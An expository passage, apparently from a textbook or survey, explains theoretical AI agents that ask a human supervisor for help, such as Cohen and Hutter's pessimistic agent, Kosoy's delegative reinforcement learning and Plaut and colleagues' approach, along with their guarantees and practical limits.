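An agent that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, derive one from a pessimistic way of planning. Their agent starts with a very large collection of world models, each a complete account of how the world might respond to its actions. It gives every model a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes. It then takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total probability. Its own policy maximises expected return in the worst of them:

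$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models the agent has kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the agent ignores roughly the least plausible 5%.

The result of this calculation is the pessimistic value. Before each step, the agent also randomly picks one world model and one model of the supervisor, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that supervisor would earn in that world. It asks for help if that amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin. It also asks if the pessimistic value is zero, which means every policy earns nothing in at least one plausible world.

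Cohen and Hutter prove that if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, though the supervisor may. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it in advance.

To see why, take the event "the robot drives into the lift shaft". One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until this happens, then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, this disaster model predicts everything as well as the true model does, so no observation can make it less probable relative to the true model. While it remains in the set, driving into the shaft has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the supervisor. By contrast, the agents that had to be optimal in every computable world kept trying dangerous actions in case one led to endless reward.

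Cohen and Hutter's bound on the probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time simplifies to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the disaster model. If $w$ is one in a million and the designer wants this probability to be at most 1%, $1-\beta$ has to be one in a hundred million. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the theorem promises nothing about any event whose disaster model starts out with a probability of 5% or less. Cohen and Hutter reply that the supervisor can act alone for a while first. The true model then gains probability, and the disaster model gains in proportion.

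The theorem applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad. A first trip by the short route is one such event, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves it to the supervisor. After the supervisor has made that trip, the robot may start using the route even if $p$ is 0.03, because it maximises worst-case *expected* return and has no limit on the probability of a fall. The theorem applies only to events determined by the history so far and the agent's chosen action, such as taking a route. It does not cover falls, which also depend on chance.

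### Why its requests become rare

As evidence accumulates, false models either become improbable or make the same predictions as the true model about the policies in use. As long as the agent keeps asking, these include the supervisor's policy, so the agent learns how much reward it gets. The agent's own policy eventually does at least as well. A randomly chosen pair of models then rarely predicts more reward than the agent can get by itself, so the probability that the agent asks tends to zero.

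The agent can also outperform its supervisor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the supervisor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But their theorems only describe the long run, so a designer can't use them to predict how many requests the agent will make in the first year.

Nobody can run this agent in a realistic environment, because it would have to update the probabilities of infinitely many world models and compare every policy in each model it kept. Cohen and Hutter say the calculation is tractable only for very simple collections of models, and offer the agent as an ideal for others to approximate. An approximation may lose the guarantee. For example, a designer might replace the models with five neural networks trained on the robot's experience. If all five wrongly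 predicted that the lift shaft was ordinary floor, the robot would have no reason to avoid it.

### Delegating exploration

The Mentee agent of Cohen and colleagues instead asks for help when it expects to learn a lot from watching the supervisor, measured by how much its beliefs about the world and the supervisor would change. It has only a finite amount to learn, so its requests also become rare. In the long run it performs at least as well as the supervisor. Between requests it maximises expected return under its own beliefs, so it lacks the pessimistic agent's protection against unprecedented events.

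*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a bound for a finite planning horizon, under stronger assumptions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, about both the world and the supervisor. The supervisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, so any action the supervisor might take is safe. The supervisor also takes the best long-run action with at least some small probability.

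The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a period of time. Before each action, it checks whether the supervisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, it delegates the step to the supervisor. For example, if one remaining hypothesis implies that the technician never enters the loading bay, the delivery robot would not enter it on its own. It would let the technician choose the route and learn something about the bay from the choice.

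With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Kosoy shows that its total loss grows in proportion to the 3/4 power of this horizon, and its number of delegations in proportion to the 1/4 power. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10, but the factors in front of them are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and a supervisor who takes the best action a tenth of the time, the bound on the loss exceeds the maximum possible loss for horizons under 32 million steps, even leaving out an unspecified constant. The method also requires finite numbers of states and actions, which rules out most robots with cameras.

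### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues avoid listing hypotheses about the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent's payoff at each step is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step. Its overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs, so small risks accumulate, as they did for the robot with ten shortcuts. The agent never sees its payoffs and can learn only by asking what the supervisor would do. Its regret is the supervisor's chance of survival minus its own.

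The main assumption, local generalization, is about similarity between situations:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here $\mu$ is the payoff and $\pi^m$ is the supervisor's policy. The left-hand side is the change in safety if the agent is in situation $x$ but follows the supervisor's advice for situation $x'$. Suppose the technician has told the robot how fast to drive through 2 mm of water, and $L$ is 0.001 per millimetre. Driving at that speed through 5 mm adds at most 0.003 to the risk, compared with asking again.

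Similarity alone does not solve the problem, because small errors add up. In a simplified case of the impossibility proof, the possible situations are divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the supervisor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. When $L = 1$, a wrong choice adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average. But an agent that has asked for help in a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving a million steps, while the supervisor would certainly survive.

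The agent therefore also needs a supervisor whose policy is simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples, such as "slow down when the water is deeper than some fixed depth". A learnable policy limits how many mistakes the agent makes, while similarity limits the harm of each one. Plaut and colleagues show that learnability alone is not enough either.

Their algorithm learns to predict the supervisor's choices, partly by asking at random times. Before following a prediction, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the supervisor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the supervisor. It needs a way to measure how different two situations are but doesn't need to know $L$.

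A later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also seek reward in a world with traps and no resets. If the agent takes a million steps and one number describes each situation, it asks whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.001 away. Up to constants and logarithms, it makes about 32 wrong choices, each adding at most $0.001L$ to the risk, so its regret is about $0.032L$. The factor 0.032 is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ for $T$ steps and $n$ dimensions, and the share of steps on which the agent asks and its average loss of reward scale with the same factor.

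| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Factor after a million steps | Steps needed to halve the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 16 times as many |
| 2 | 0.10 | 64 times as many |
| 5 | 0.32 | 4,096 times as many |
| 10 | 0.53 | 4.2 million times as many |

With ten numbers, the agent would still ask about half the time after a million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it has to measure distances perfectly and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. They expect that existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would not have to cover every kind of situation by asking.

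### When the supervisor is wrong, slow or absent

All of these guarantees depend on the supervisor. A single fatal choice by the supervisor would violate Kosoy's assumption. Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect supervisor, but promise only that the agent will be nearly as safe. If the supervisor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches this has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 steps. They reply that high-stakes applications need a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can find one, it may be better to avoid the application.

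People who watch constantly also get tired. At Saunders and colleagues' rate of 0.8 seconds per observation, a person overseeing the careful Pong agent would see a dangerous action about once every 22 hours, and could easily miss it. An agent that asks for help doesn't need constant supervision, but it may fail to ask when it should.

A supervisor's slowness matters most when the agent can't wait. Saunders and colleagues rule out their method for inherently fast tasks. They suggest that when waiting is harmless, the agent could hold back a doubtful action until a person has reviewed it.

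Liaw and Plaut object that as the number of AI systems grows, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor. The problem is worse the more often the agents ask for help. Suppose each robot makes one decision a minute and a technician can answer one question a minute. One technician can then serve about 30 robots if they ask for help with 3% of their decisions, but at most two if they ask for help with about half. Liaw and Plaut propose letting the agent abstain instead, which also helps when a supervisor is on the way.

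The hardest case is a supervisor who doesn't know the risk either. A technician who has taken the short route 50 times without a fall may sincerely recommend it. But if $p$ is 0.03, more than one in five technicians who made 50 trips would never have seen a fall, and 50 safe trips establish only, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is below 0.058. The designer should ask how many trips the advice rests on and under what conditions the technician made them.
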